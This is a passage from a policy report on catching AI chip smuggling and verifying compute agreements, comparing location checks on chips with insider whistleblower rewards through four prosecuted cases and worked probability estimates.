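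Supporters reply that checks could increase lawful sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) predicted in its findings "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, said that with verification technology "you can have your cake and eat it too". If BIS can tell that chips stay in Malaysia, it has less reason to block exports there.

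The AI Diffusion Rule set a precedent by requiring companies seeking one kind of authorisation to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country. Burga notes that BIS listed timed checks as a possible method. But the Trump administration never enforced that rule, and the new bill doesn't guarantee buyers anything in return for accepting checks. Under the June text, Commerce would only recommend ways to loosen the controls for chips that have location checks. The budget office expects BIS to deny more licences under the bill. A data centre operator in Malaysia would have more reason to cooperate if the law promised a faster licence, or an exemption, for passing the check.

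### Who stands to gain

Nvidia and AMD would bear much of the cost of the bill and could lose sales, and the Semiconductor Industry Association represents chip companies. Nvidia had already helped to remove a different chip bill from the previous year's defence package, with White House backing. Among the bill's supporters, GeoComply sells location-verification technology and could gain customers from a legal requirement. Other supporters, such as the Heritage Foundation, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, and the advocacy group FDD Action, in its *Action Alert* (2026), argue from national security and do not sell such technology.

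The June text could give American cloud companies an advantage over foreign competitors. It would let a company with a US headquarters vouch for chips it controls, but a foreign company could do so only if Commerce judged it reliable. Otherwise, the foreign company might have to accept audits or install new firmware.

### China's reaction

The Chinese government treated the proposals as a security threat well before any became law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and told Nvidia to submit documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors allowing remote control.

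The regulator didn't publish technical evidence of a backdoor. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise the alarm whether or not it believed the accusation. But American politicians were proposing to track exported chips, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry about what might come next. When senators moved in July 2026 to add the three chip bills to the defence package, Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

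### Could a supplier use the chips as a weapon?

The same worry applies to countries on better terms with the United States. A supplier state can already refuse to sell a country more chips, but the power to disable installed chips would give it a far stronger threat. Suppose a country has 50,000 imported chips and the supplier cuts off new sales. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, only about 900 would fail over four years, and the rest would be ageing but usable. With a kill switch, the supplier could disable all 50,000 in an afternoon, along with every hospital, bank and ministry system that ran on them.

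A check that only reports avoids this, because the chip keeps working whether or not it passes. But the buyer still has to trust the manufacturer, which controls the firmware, not to release a later update that makes the chip stop when it fails a check. The June text offers limited reassurance. Nothing in it directs Commerce to require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). But this wording doesn't forbid Commerce to require one, or a manufacturer to add one voluntarily, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. An outright ban on both mechanisms would give buyers a clearer assurance.

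The bill might make an existing danger harder to avoid, since manufacturers can already write firmware that disables a chip. A cautious buyer can now refuse updates, but if the location check depends on current firmware, refusing could make its chips fail the check. Letting the buyer inspect each update before installing it would help, and so would requiring a second signature from the buyer's government or a neutral body. A country that still didn't trust the firmware could ask for site audits instead, since the June text lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company. Audits would reveal more about the building than a landmark server does.

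Location reports could also give the supplier leverage. A timed check reveals little by itself, since it locates a chip only to within hundreds of kilometres and the exporter often has to declare the site anyway. A registry of every chip and its user is more revealing, and Fleet Intelligence's workload data could show when a foreign data centre was busy. An independent operator could limit what BIS learns by giving it only a pass or a fail for each chip. Buyers would also need a way to contest a false alarm before BIS cut off their supplies.

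## What brought real chip smuggling cases to light?

Supporters of rewards and of location checks each predict that their method would catch smugglers the present system misses. Four cases allow a rough test of these predictions: servers that Super Micro sold to a buyer in South-East Asia, chips that TSMC made for Huawei, a ring that relabelled Nvidia hardware in New Jersey (which US agents broke up in Operation Gatekeeper), and a fraud case in Singapore. Many of the details are still allegations.

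| Case | Goods involved | Began | Interrupted | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | Around October 2023 | March 2026 | Not public |
| TSMC and Huawei | Roughly 2 to 3 million chip dies | Unclear | October 2024 | Teardown of a Huawei product |
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of chips | By November 2023 | May 2025 | Not public |
| Singapore | About $390 million of servers | By 2023 | February 2025 | Anonymous tip |

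### Super Micro and the dummy servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Super Micro is not a defendant.

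The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives of a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and they then went on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for the journey to China, although nobody involved had a licence.

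Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. The department gives no total for the share that reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped control access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

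The real servers had already gone to China, so the group allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for the auditors to count. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The group reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker unboxing the replicas, using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, and repacking everything in Super Micro packaging.

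Sun then made false statements to the Commerce officer, according to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The Justice Department's announcement does not specify whether the officer believed him, who owned the cameras, or when investigators got the footage.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He will be sentenced in September 2027, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence. Chang has not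 appeared in court. Super Micro says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

If the allegations are true, many other people knew, including executives at Company-1, several brokers, and perhaps the workers who repacked the servers and whoever supplied the thousands of replicas. At least one person was uneasy. According to the indictment, quoted in Fortune (2026), an executive discussing orders with Liaw sent him an article about chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." In August 2025, a broker sent Liaw a link to a Justice Department announcement of more arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with a string of sobbing emojis and continued the scheme.

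The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS with the investigation, but why they opened it is not public. Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious. Nvidia was also worried, and by December 2024 it had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in South-East Asia, according to Fortune (2025). Either company's concerns or an informant might have led to the investigation, but no published evidence shows that any of them did.

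A location check would probably have exposed the scheme, though not immediately. Company-1 was supposedly storing the servers, and a server in a box can't answer a challenge, so a failure to respond would not have seemed suspicious at first. But at $25,000 a chip, $510 million of servers could hold up to 20,000 chips, and a real cloud company would be unlikely to buy that many in a few weeks and leave them in boxes for months. The visiting inspectors could also have plugged in a few servers and had them sign a challenge. A replica would have failed this test even with the right stickers, because it has no key to sign with.

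The kind of audit that allegedly failed here would satisfy the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act. The case is a good reason not to rely on audits unless the auditors switch the machines on.

A reward might have prompted some of the people who knew to come forward. Super Micro has its headquarters in California and could pay a large fine, so an informant could have hoped for a large award. The worried executive is an obvious candidate, though reporting might have meant confessing to a part in the scheme. The compliance staff are less obvious candidates, because the accused men allegedly arranged what the auditors saw, and the staff may have had little more than a suspicion to report. Any award would also depend on BIS fining someone who could pay, but so far prosecutors have charged only individuals.

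### The chip that TechInsights bought

TSMC's production for Huawei came to light after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see how they were made, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for running AI. The firm ground down the card's processor to examine the structures inside, as heise's *Surprise* describes. The processor was apparently Huawei's Ascend 910B, and it contained TSMC technology. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020.

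When the finding became public in October 2024, both companies denied doing business together. TSMC said it had supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020, and Huawei said it had "never launched the 910B chip" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). TSMC might still have made the chips legally, before the ban, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* pointed out.

That explanation soon looked weak. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese company that had ordered a chip closely resembling Huawei's. Sophgo denies any link to Huawei. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained as many as two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a processor) through shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. SemiAnalysis puts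 the number at more than 2.9 million.

Accounts differ on how much credit TSMC deserves. Reuters reported that TSMC told the US government only after TechInsights published its finding. DIGITIMES Asia relays TSMC's version, that it promptly reported a suspicious order for a chip that resembled Huawei's processor. People inside TSMC helped expose the scheme if they spotted the order themselves, but TechInsights deserves nearly all the credit if they looked only after hearing about its teardown.

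No location check on exported chips would have found any of this. The dies left TSMC as components and ended up in Huawei's own products, which no American registry would list and whose firmware Huawei controls. Even perfect tracking of the dies would not have helped much, because the alleged deception was about who the customer was. Sophgo, the customer on the order form, is based in China, so finding the dies there would have been consistent with the order.

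A teardown is powerful evidence for this kind of violation because one card can expose a supply chain that produced millions of dies, without any insider taking a risk. But it shows only who made a chip, so taking apart a smuggled H100 would confirm what it was but not how it reached China. A teardown also can't show how many other such chips exist, which is partly why the two estimates are almost a million dies apart.

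A reward would have been most likely to draw a tip from someone at TSMC. The company had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei, so engineers who had worked on that chip might have recognised a closely related design when a different customer submitted it. TSMC could also afford a large fine. It is not known whether anyone there recognised the design before the teardown. Employees of Sophgo or Huawei would have known more, but they would have risked prosecution in China for reporting it to BIS.

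### Relabelling in New Jersey

The ring in Operation Gatekeeper exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty. Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice describes Yuan as the chief executive of a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing.

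Two sworn statements by BIS agents describe the investigation in far more detail than the Super Micro announcement does. Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, says the conspiracy began by November 2023. On 10 May 2025, agents interviewed a representative of the firm that leased a warehouse in New Jersey. The representative told them that 14 pallets were waiting there and 26 more were on the way, and gave them photographs of opened Nvidia products from an earlier shipment.

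This may have been a tip, but Fox doesn't say whether the representative contacted the agents first. The agents were already investigating the ring by then, and Fox doesn't explain what started the investigation.

On 12 May an undercover agent watched two men cover Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. When he asked why, one said it was for "export purposes". The next day agents began removing the goods, which were worth more than $30 million. The people waiting for the shipment thought the undercover agent had stolen it, and one of them offered him $1 million to give it back. They sent six people to check the hardware, then wired the money to a bank account that the government had set up.

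At least four of the six worked for Yuan's company. The agents had approached another employee there, who agreed to give them information without payment. On 28 May he told them that a shipment of Nvidia chips was sitting in the company's Virginia office. A colleague of the smugglers asked him to strip off the Nvidia labels, and he did so and gave them to the agents. The agents followed the shipment to another New Jersey warehouse and detained it in June, two days before it was due to fly to Taiwan via San Francisco. It contained 85 older A100 chips worth about $663,000, listed in the paperwork as "contactors controller".

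One of the men who had changed labels at the first warehouse also talked, but only after his arrest. According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), he said Gong had hired him, paid him in cash or by cheque, and added him to a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". He estimated that a related chat had 20 to 30 members. He said Gong never told him what the relabelling was for, but he had seen videos on Chinese platforms explaining that such products could not go to China, and he suspected that "it was not a good thing".

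He resembles the warehouse worker in the earlier Malaysian example, and his case shows why money might not be enough. He had entered the United States illegally, so contacting a federal agency could have led to his deportation. A reward that BIS might pay years later would do little to offset that risk. An offer of legal status, such as the S visas that Beri and Baker suggest for foreign informants, might have persuaded him to report.

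The warehouse representative had less to fear and could see that the orders lacked the usual description of the contents. A reward would have given the representative a reason to call BIS as soon as boxes marked "Nvidia" appeared without proper paperwork. But the Senate's reward bill would base awards on fines, and most of what the agents recovered in May was hardware.

A location check could not have found the chips in New Jersey, because they were on pallets with no power. The ring also told suppliers that some of its purchases were for American customers, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips that go abroad. A registry of chips inside the United States would have covered those purchases, but the chips might have been in Hong Kong by the time anyone noticed that they weren't responding. Agents stopped them before they left.

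Export paperwork might have exposed the ring sooner than either method. From 12 March 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations for "adapter groups" and similar goods bound for a freight depot near Toronto's airport, and left the export-control classification blank. Agents looked up these filings in May. An automatic search for blank classifications could have flagged them two months earlier, but it would also have flagged any honest exporter who left the field empty.

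### An anonymous tip in Singapore

The Singapore case is the only one that officials openly attribute to a tip. On 26 February 2025, police raided premises and arrested three men, whom prosecutors charged with fraud the next day. A few days later, home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, which had not come from the United States or any other government (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

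Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The police suspected someone had lied about where the servers would end up. Such a lie can be fraud under Singapore law, so the police could act without enforcing American export controls. Shanmugam called the case "unrelated" to attempts to evade those controls, but also said the servers might contain items the controls covered.

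One of the accused, Li Ming, allegedly made a false statement to a server supplier in 2023, according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025). If he did, the deception began more than a year before the raids. Singapore Law Watch reports that prosecutors put the amount at $140 million in Li's case and $250 million in the other two men's cases.

Prosecutors charged four companies in the case in July 2026, by which time the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). In November they charged a fifth person over the purchase of 917 servers in 41 transactions, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

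Nobody has said publicly who sent the tip. It could have been an employee, a competitor who had lost business, or an outsider who had studied shipping records. The case shows that an anonymous message can start a large investigation without any known promise of money, but because the sender may not have been an insider, it isn't evidence that insiders are willing to report.

The case does show what a reward for reporting would have to compete with. Prosecutors believe that one of the accused, Alan Wei, received an eight-figure dividend and that another, Aaron Woon, received a seven-figure bonus from a company in the case. If that is right, an uncertain reward several years away would not have tempted either of them much, though a clerk or driver on an ordinary salary would have found it more attractive.

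A location check would have been more useful here than in New Jersey. Singapore's police could follow the servers as far as Malaysia, but Shanmugam said, "we have no visibility beyond our borders." He had to ask the American and Malaysian governments for help. If the chips had been running in Malaysia, quick replies to a nearby landmark server would have confirmed this within a day. If thousands had not replied, the police would have had a better reason to suspect that the servers had been moved elsewhere. They would still have needed documents or witnesses to show that the accused knew about it.

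### The cases nobody found

None of the four cases is known to have been exposed by a location check or an American reward for reporting export violations. This is not evidence against either method, because no law required the checks and BIS had no reward programme of its own.

The prosecutions suggest that large-scale smuggling requires many people. If the allegations are true, the Super Micro, Gatekeeper and Singapore cases involved brokers, freight companies, warehouse staff and people to produce false documents. But the people who knew the most were often the organisers. Those lower down, such as the man with the labels, knew only part of the scheme and usually had a reason to stay out of trouble.

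It is much harder to judge how often tips expose smuggling. One of the four cases is known to have begun with a tip, and it is unclear whether the Super Micro and Gatekeeper investigations did too. Prosecutors have good reasons not to reveal their sources and methods, since naming an informant could endanger her and describing an investigative method helps other smugglers avoid it. Fox states that his affidavit includes only enough information to establish probable cause.

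Known cases are also a biased sample of all smuggling. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes respectable-looking companies, stops in South-East Asia and relabelled goods in one federal prosecution after another. Most smuggling may work this way, or investigators may have learned to look for this pattern and miss the rest. The goods in the Super Micro, Gatekeeper and Singapore cases were worth about $3 billion in total, most of it from the Super Micro case. That total is less than a fifth of the value of the chips in Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

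The bias could easily exaggerate how many insiders a typical ring has. Suppose there are 100 large smuggling rings with dozens of members each, and 1,000 small ones run by two or three relatives. If the authorities uncover one in ten of the large rings but only one in 100 of the small ones, they will find ten of each. Half the known rings would have dozens of potential informants, compared with about 9% of all rings.

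## Which approach detects what, and how would they work together?

A smuggling ring of two or three relatives is unlikely to contain an informant, but a registered chip that never responds to a landmark server still leaves a gap in the records. Insider reporting is more useful when a company rents computing time to a forbidden customer, because the chips pass every location check while dozens of employees may know who the customer is. The table compares insider reporting with checks on the chips themselves.

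| | Insider reporting | Chip checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any violation that somebody knows about and recognises | Registered chips that are running and online |
| Speed | Anything from the same day to years later | Minutes for a single check, days or weeks to rule out faults |
| Evidence of intent | Often strong (emails, orders, testimony) | Almost none |
| False alarms | Fewer, but slow to investigate | Many, but mostly quick to recheck |
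| Cost | Staff to read and follow up tips, with awards paid from fines | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers, plus follow-up |
| Intrusion | Little access to buildings, some risk to trade secrets | Low for location, high for detailed logs |
| Dependence on the host state | Very high if the state backs the violation | High if the state will tamper with chips or networks |
| Finding undeclared chips | Possible | Not possible |

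For a treaty, the last row matters most. A chip check can only challenge chips that are on a list, but an electrician who wired an undeclared data centre could report it without one. Baker and colleagues expect the people who know about such a site to include builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and power suppliers, procurement and finance staff, and the researchers who use it. Far fewer people would know that a company had lied about a training run at a declared site.

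For export controls, evidence of intent matters more. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a server builder is liable for what a reseller does with its servers only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. A chip can't show what anyone knew. It's less clear which approach is faster. Timed checks are very fast once a chip is online, but a tip can arrive while the chips are still in the warehouse, when officials can seize them.

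The two approaches differ little in cost, because investigators are the main expense in both. How intrusive each one is depends on how it is done. A location check, for example, reveals much less than a memory snapshot. Private meetings between employees and inspectors can also leak secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on what employees may disclose and forbidding them to hand over models, data or code.

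### How published frameworks rank people and chips

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI treaty into four tasks: confirming that declared work happened as described, testing whether it followed the rules, accounting for the remaining time on known chips, and making sure nobody has a hidden cluster. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle do all four. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

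One whistleblower programme can serve all four tasks, whereas a technical layer needs a different tool for each. The programme is also ready sooner than the technology. Neither advantage makes anyone more likely to come forward, and Baker and colleagues call the programme's effectiveness "unclear" because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They also warn that a verification system is only about as good as the task it does worst, since a cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. Several layers of monitoring at declared sites are of little use if an undeclared site is easy to hide.

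Scher and Thiergart are more confident in human sources than in hardware. They think whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective" and could start within a year, with asylum for informants and reporting channels that withstand state surveillance. In November 2024 they estimated that secure on-chip location checks were at least two years away. In April 2026 Ansari still thought that location tracking with strong protection against tampering needed more research, though he considered the simpler software version close to ready.

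Avellar and Grunewald, who write about export controls, would start by monitoring the chips themselves. Timed checks would run continuously, video inspections would follow up anomalies, and inspectors would visit the riskiest sites in person. Of the ten methods they rate, timed checks score highest for effectiveness and lowest for intrusiveness. On-site inspections are rated equally effective but invasive, and checks of export paperwork rank low.

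Insider reporting is not among the ten. This is probably a choice of scope, since Grunewald has supported it elsewhere. In 2025 he and Tim Fist recommended both a reward programme and location checks, and suggested that chip companies let employees report smuggling anonymously, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*.

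The frameworks disagree about how well chip checks stand up to a state. Avellar and Grunewald's top mark means a method is hard to evade even for well-funded, state-linked buyers. But they acknowledge that a violator could speed up replies with private fibre or take over a landmark server, and they based the ratings on judgement rather than tests. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips can protect their keys from a state, and Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. The top mark seems too generous if a government is trying to evade the checks, though it seems fair for a reseller.

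Researchers also disagree about whether to look for hidden data centres. Scher and Thiergart would rather track every chip from the factory, because data centres are easy to disguise or split up, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. They think searching might work if only clusters of more than 50,000 chips mattered. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think it could find clusters closer to 10,000 chips, provided nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Their paper also compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only five protect whistleblowers.

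### Two chances of being caught

The 20 insiders in the earlier calculation had a 33% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. Suppose that chip checks have a 60% chance of exposing the same cluster. (Nobody has measured this, so the 60% is only an illustration.) If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.60) = 1 − 0.67 × 0.40 ≈ 73%.

If repression cuts the insiders' chance of detection to 4%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.96 × 0.40, or about 62%. The insiders then add less than two percentage points to the 60% chance from the chips alone.

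The same government may control both the staff and the chips, which would make chip checks a weaker safeguard against repression than they seem. It can watch the employees, order its telecoms companies to interfere with the timing messages, and pay a laboratory to extract keys. A government that works hard to stop insiders from reporting will probably also work hard to defeat the chip checks.

To see how much this matters, suppose half of all violators are careful and half are careless. Careful violators face a 4% chance of exposure by insiders and a 25% chance from chip checks. For careless violators, the chances are 62% and 95%. The averages are still 33% and 60%, but the combined results are different:

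- careful violators: 1 − 0.96 × 0.75 = 28%
- careless violators: 1 − 0.38 × 0.05 ≈ 98%

Together, the two methods catch an average of 63% of violators instead of 73%. This average is misleading because a treaty exists mainly to stop careful violators, and the methods miss nearly three quarters of them.

The two approaches can also depend on each other in a way that helps detection. Baker and colleagues point out that defeating chip checks takes people, such as engineers who find weaknesses in the hardware and technicians who tamper with it, and any of them might talk. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. If tampering raises the number of insiders from 20 to 50, and each has a 2% chance of exposing the cluster, the chance that at least one does so rises from 33% to 64%. If repression cuts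 each insider's chance to 0.2%, the overall chance rises only from 4% to about 10%, so a state that can silence its staff can also involve more of them with less risk.

The number of insiders may fall. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, but Baker and colleagues expect automation to shrink such teams. Builders and maintenance staff would probably be among the last to be replaced.

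### A thousand alarms a day

False alarms limit how many chips a monitor can usefully check. If a million honest chips each answer one challenge a day, and the check wrongly fails one in every 1,000, there will be

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a day.

For comparison, the SEC, which covers all of American finance, receives about 70 tips a day. If each alarm took an investigator half a day, BIS would need 500 investigators working every day of the year just to clear them.

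Software can clear most of these failures by repeating the check, since network delays rarely last. Failures with lasting causes, such as a broken chip or a new firewall, will remain. If these make up 5% of the total, BIS still has 50 cases a day. Nobody can make this estimate for some other kinds of monitoring. For example, Ansari found no published study of how often power measurements wrongly identify AI training.

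Tips can help investigators decide which of the remaining cases to pursue. Suppose one company in 100 is diverting chips, so the odds against any particular company being a diverter are 99 to 1. Suppose also that a suspicious run of failed checks is 20 times as likely at a diverter as at an honest company, and that a credible tip is 30 times as likely. The evidence multiplies the odds:

| Evidence | Odds of diversion | Probability |
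|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| Failed checks only | 20 : 99 | 17% |
| Tip only | 30 : 99 | 23% |
| Both | 600 : 99 | 86% |

Neither kind of evidence alone justifies a penalty, but together they make a good case for a thorough investigation. The multiplication is valid only if the tip and the failed checks are independent. An employee who reports her company because she heard that its chips had failed a check adds almost no new evidence, so investigators should always ask how she knows.

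### From a tip to an inspection

Suppose a technician at a Malaysian data centre tells BIS that 500 of the centre's 10,000 chips left on a lorry last week, and sends their serial numbers. BIS can first compare her list with the registry and the record of timed replies. If those 500 chips stopped replying on the night she says they left, she is probably right. If they are still replying from near Kuala Lumpur, either she is wrong or somebody has copied their keys.

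BIS could then ask to see the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose "random return requests", in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send specific chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from China. Embassy or consulate staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

The tip makes these requests much more effective. If 5% of the chips are missing, 20 requests for randomly chosen chips would include at least one missing chip only 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). With the technician's list, one request might be enough, though BIS should mix chips from her list with others so that nobody can identify her from the requests.

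If the owner can't produce the chips, inspectors should visit, switch on a sample of the machines and have them sign a challenge. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have signed one. This test would establish that chips are missing, but BIS would still need emails from the technician or someone else to show who knew.

### From a failed check to the staff

An investigation can also begin with evidence from the chips. Suppose 600 chips owned by one company stop replying in the same week, and nobody has sent a tip. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in an extreme case, a demand that the company switch off its clusters.

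The company replies that it has put the chips in storage. An auditor asks to see them by live video. Someone carries a camera through the warehouse and opens the boxes the auditor picks. They also hold up a code the auditor has just supplied, which makes it harder to substitute an old recording or an AI-generated video. Many of the boxes are empty.

Investigators now know roughly when the chips went offline, so they can find out who was on shift, who booked the lorry and who recorded the payment, and interview each of them separately. If a manager has made up a story that the chips are in storage, the shipping clerk may not know to repeat it. Abroad, BIS would usually need the local authorities to conduct the interviews, and a government that was protecting the company would refuse.

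An employee who was afraid to report may be more willing to answer questions, because the investigators already know chips are missing and her colleagues can't tell what she added. But if she waits for an interview, she may not qualify for a reward, because the Senate's bill would pay only people who volunteer information that Commerce doesn't already have. Congress could make clear that evidence of who ordered a diversion counts as new even if Commerce already knows the chips are missing.

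### Using a tip without exposing its source

If inspectors arrive unannounced a week after a technician sees something suspicious, her employer can infer that somebody talked. Routine inspections can hide the connection. If inspectors visit ten sites a month, nine at random and one because of a tip, each owner can infer only a one in ten chance that an informant prompted the visit. Inspectors would have to make ten visits even in months without a tip, or the extra visit would give her away.

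Chip checks provide more cover for informants. At an error rate of 0.1%, a site with 5,000 chips will have at least one failed check on more than 99% of days, so inspectors can nearly always give a genuine failure as the reason for their visit. But they must sometimes visit over equally minor failures when there has been no tip, or companies will learn that a visit about a single failed check means there is an informant.

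Meeting an inspector is dangerous too. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require companies to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the inspectorate controls, for visits of equal length. Observers outside then couldn't tell which employees had reported a violation. Inside, an employee could read her employer's declarations on a computer, with a representative of each side in the room but unable to see the screen. A technician who has installed 12,000 chips might notice that her employer had declared only 8,000, and could report the difference without knowing the rules.

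A government could respond by sending only its most loyal staff or by sending impostors. The inspectorate could check visitors' identities against published research and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their job should know. Each impostor would also be another person who could expose the deception. But these visits require the government's permission, and a government that is hiding something has a strong reason to restrict them.

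### The reseller and the large company

A tip from someone at a warehouse, freight company or bank is more likely to stop the shipment by the shell company in Malaysia than a check that begins after installation. But if the ring is a family that does its own relabelling, there may be nobody to send a tip.

Grunewald and Fist propose a notification rule that would narrow this gap, Export Compliance Daily reports. Companies would have to notify BIS within a month of starting a transaction that transferred more than 100 controlled items to a new foreign owner or location. Smugglers wouldn't comply, but honest suppliers would, so BIS would know which buyer to ask if the chips never came online. Chip checks could also reveal patterns among suppliers. If three of a distributor's customers had vanished along with their chips, investigators would have reason to interview its sales staff.

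Both methods work best against a large company that wants to stay in business. Its chips are online, it has many employees, and it can pay a fine big enough to fund a large award. It can't easily keep compliance staff from noticing missing chips, and an employee who notices has a strong reason to report it. The company's best option for evading the rules may be to leave the chips where they are and sell computing time to a forbidden customer.

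Location checks can't detect how much computing each cloud customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report twice a year how many operations each customer has used, backed by billing records. A customer could stay below any limit by splitting its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. If the customer is a front company, its ownership records may look legitimate, and the best evidence may come from a salesperson who knows who is really paying.

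### A state that hides a cluster

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which shows the danger of checking only what a government declares. More accurate measurements at the declared sites would not have solved the problem, because Iraq had left the secret work out of its declarations.

The IAEA later moved to what it calls a state-level approach, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. It now considers a broad range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities and tailors its inspections accordingly. It still depends on others for many of its leads, and Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

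A chip registry has the same weakness as Iraq's declarations, because chip checks can't detect a cluster that the state builds from chips that were never registered. In the earlier calculation, insider reporting and chip checks together had a 62% chance of exposing a cluster even under repression. If the chips are unregistered, that falls to 4%, the chance from insider reporting alone.

There may be enough such chips for a very large cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and ten times the number of chips xAI had in Memphis when it trained Grok 3.

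Satellites can find large sites if their owners aren't hiding them. A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and typically needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. Small sites also employ fewer people, so informants are scarcer at the sites satellites are likely to miss. If a state actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

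Whether a small hidden site matters depends on a treaty's limit on training compute. At the speeds in the earlier training example, 1,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The hidden site would reach the lowest limit in 29 days and the highest in about 79 years. A strict treaty therefore needs informants at small sites much more than a permissive one does, although these sites have the fewest informants.

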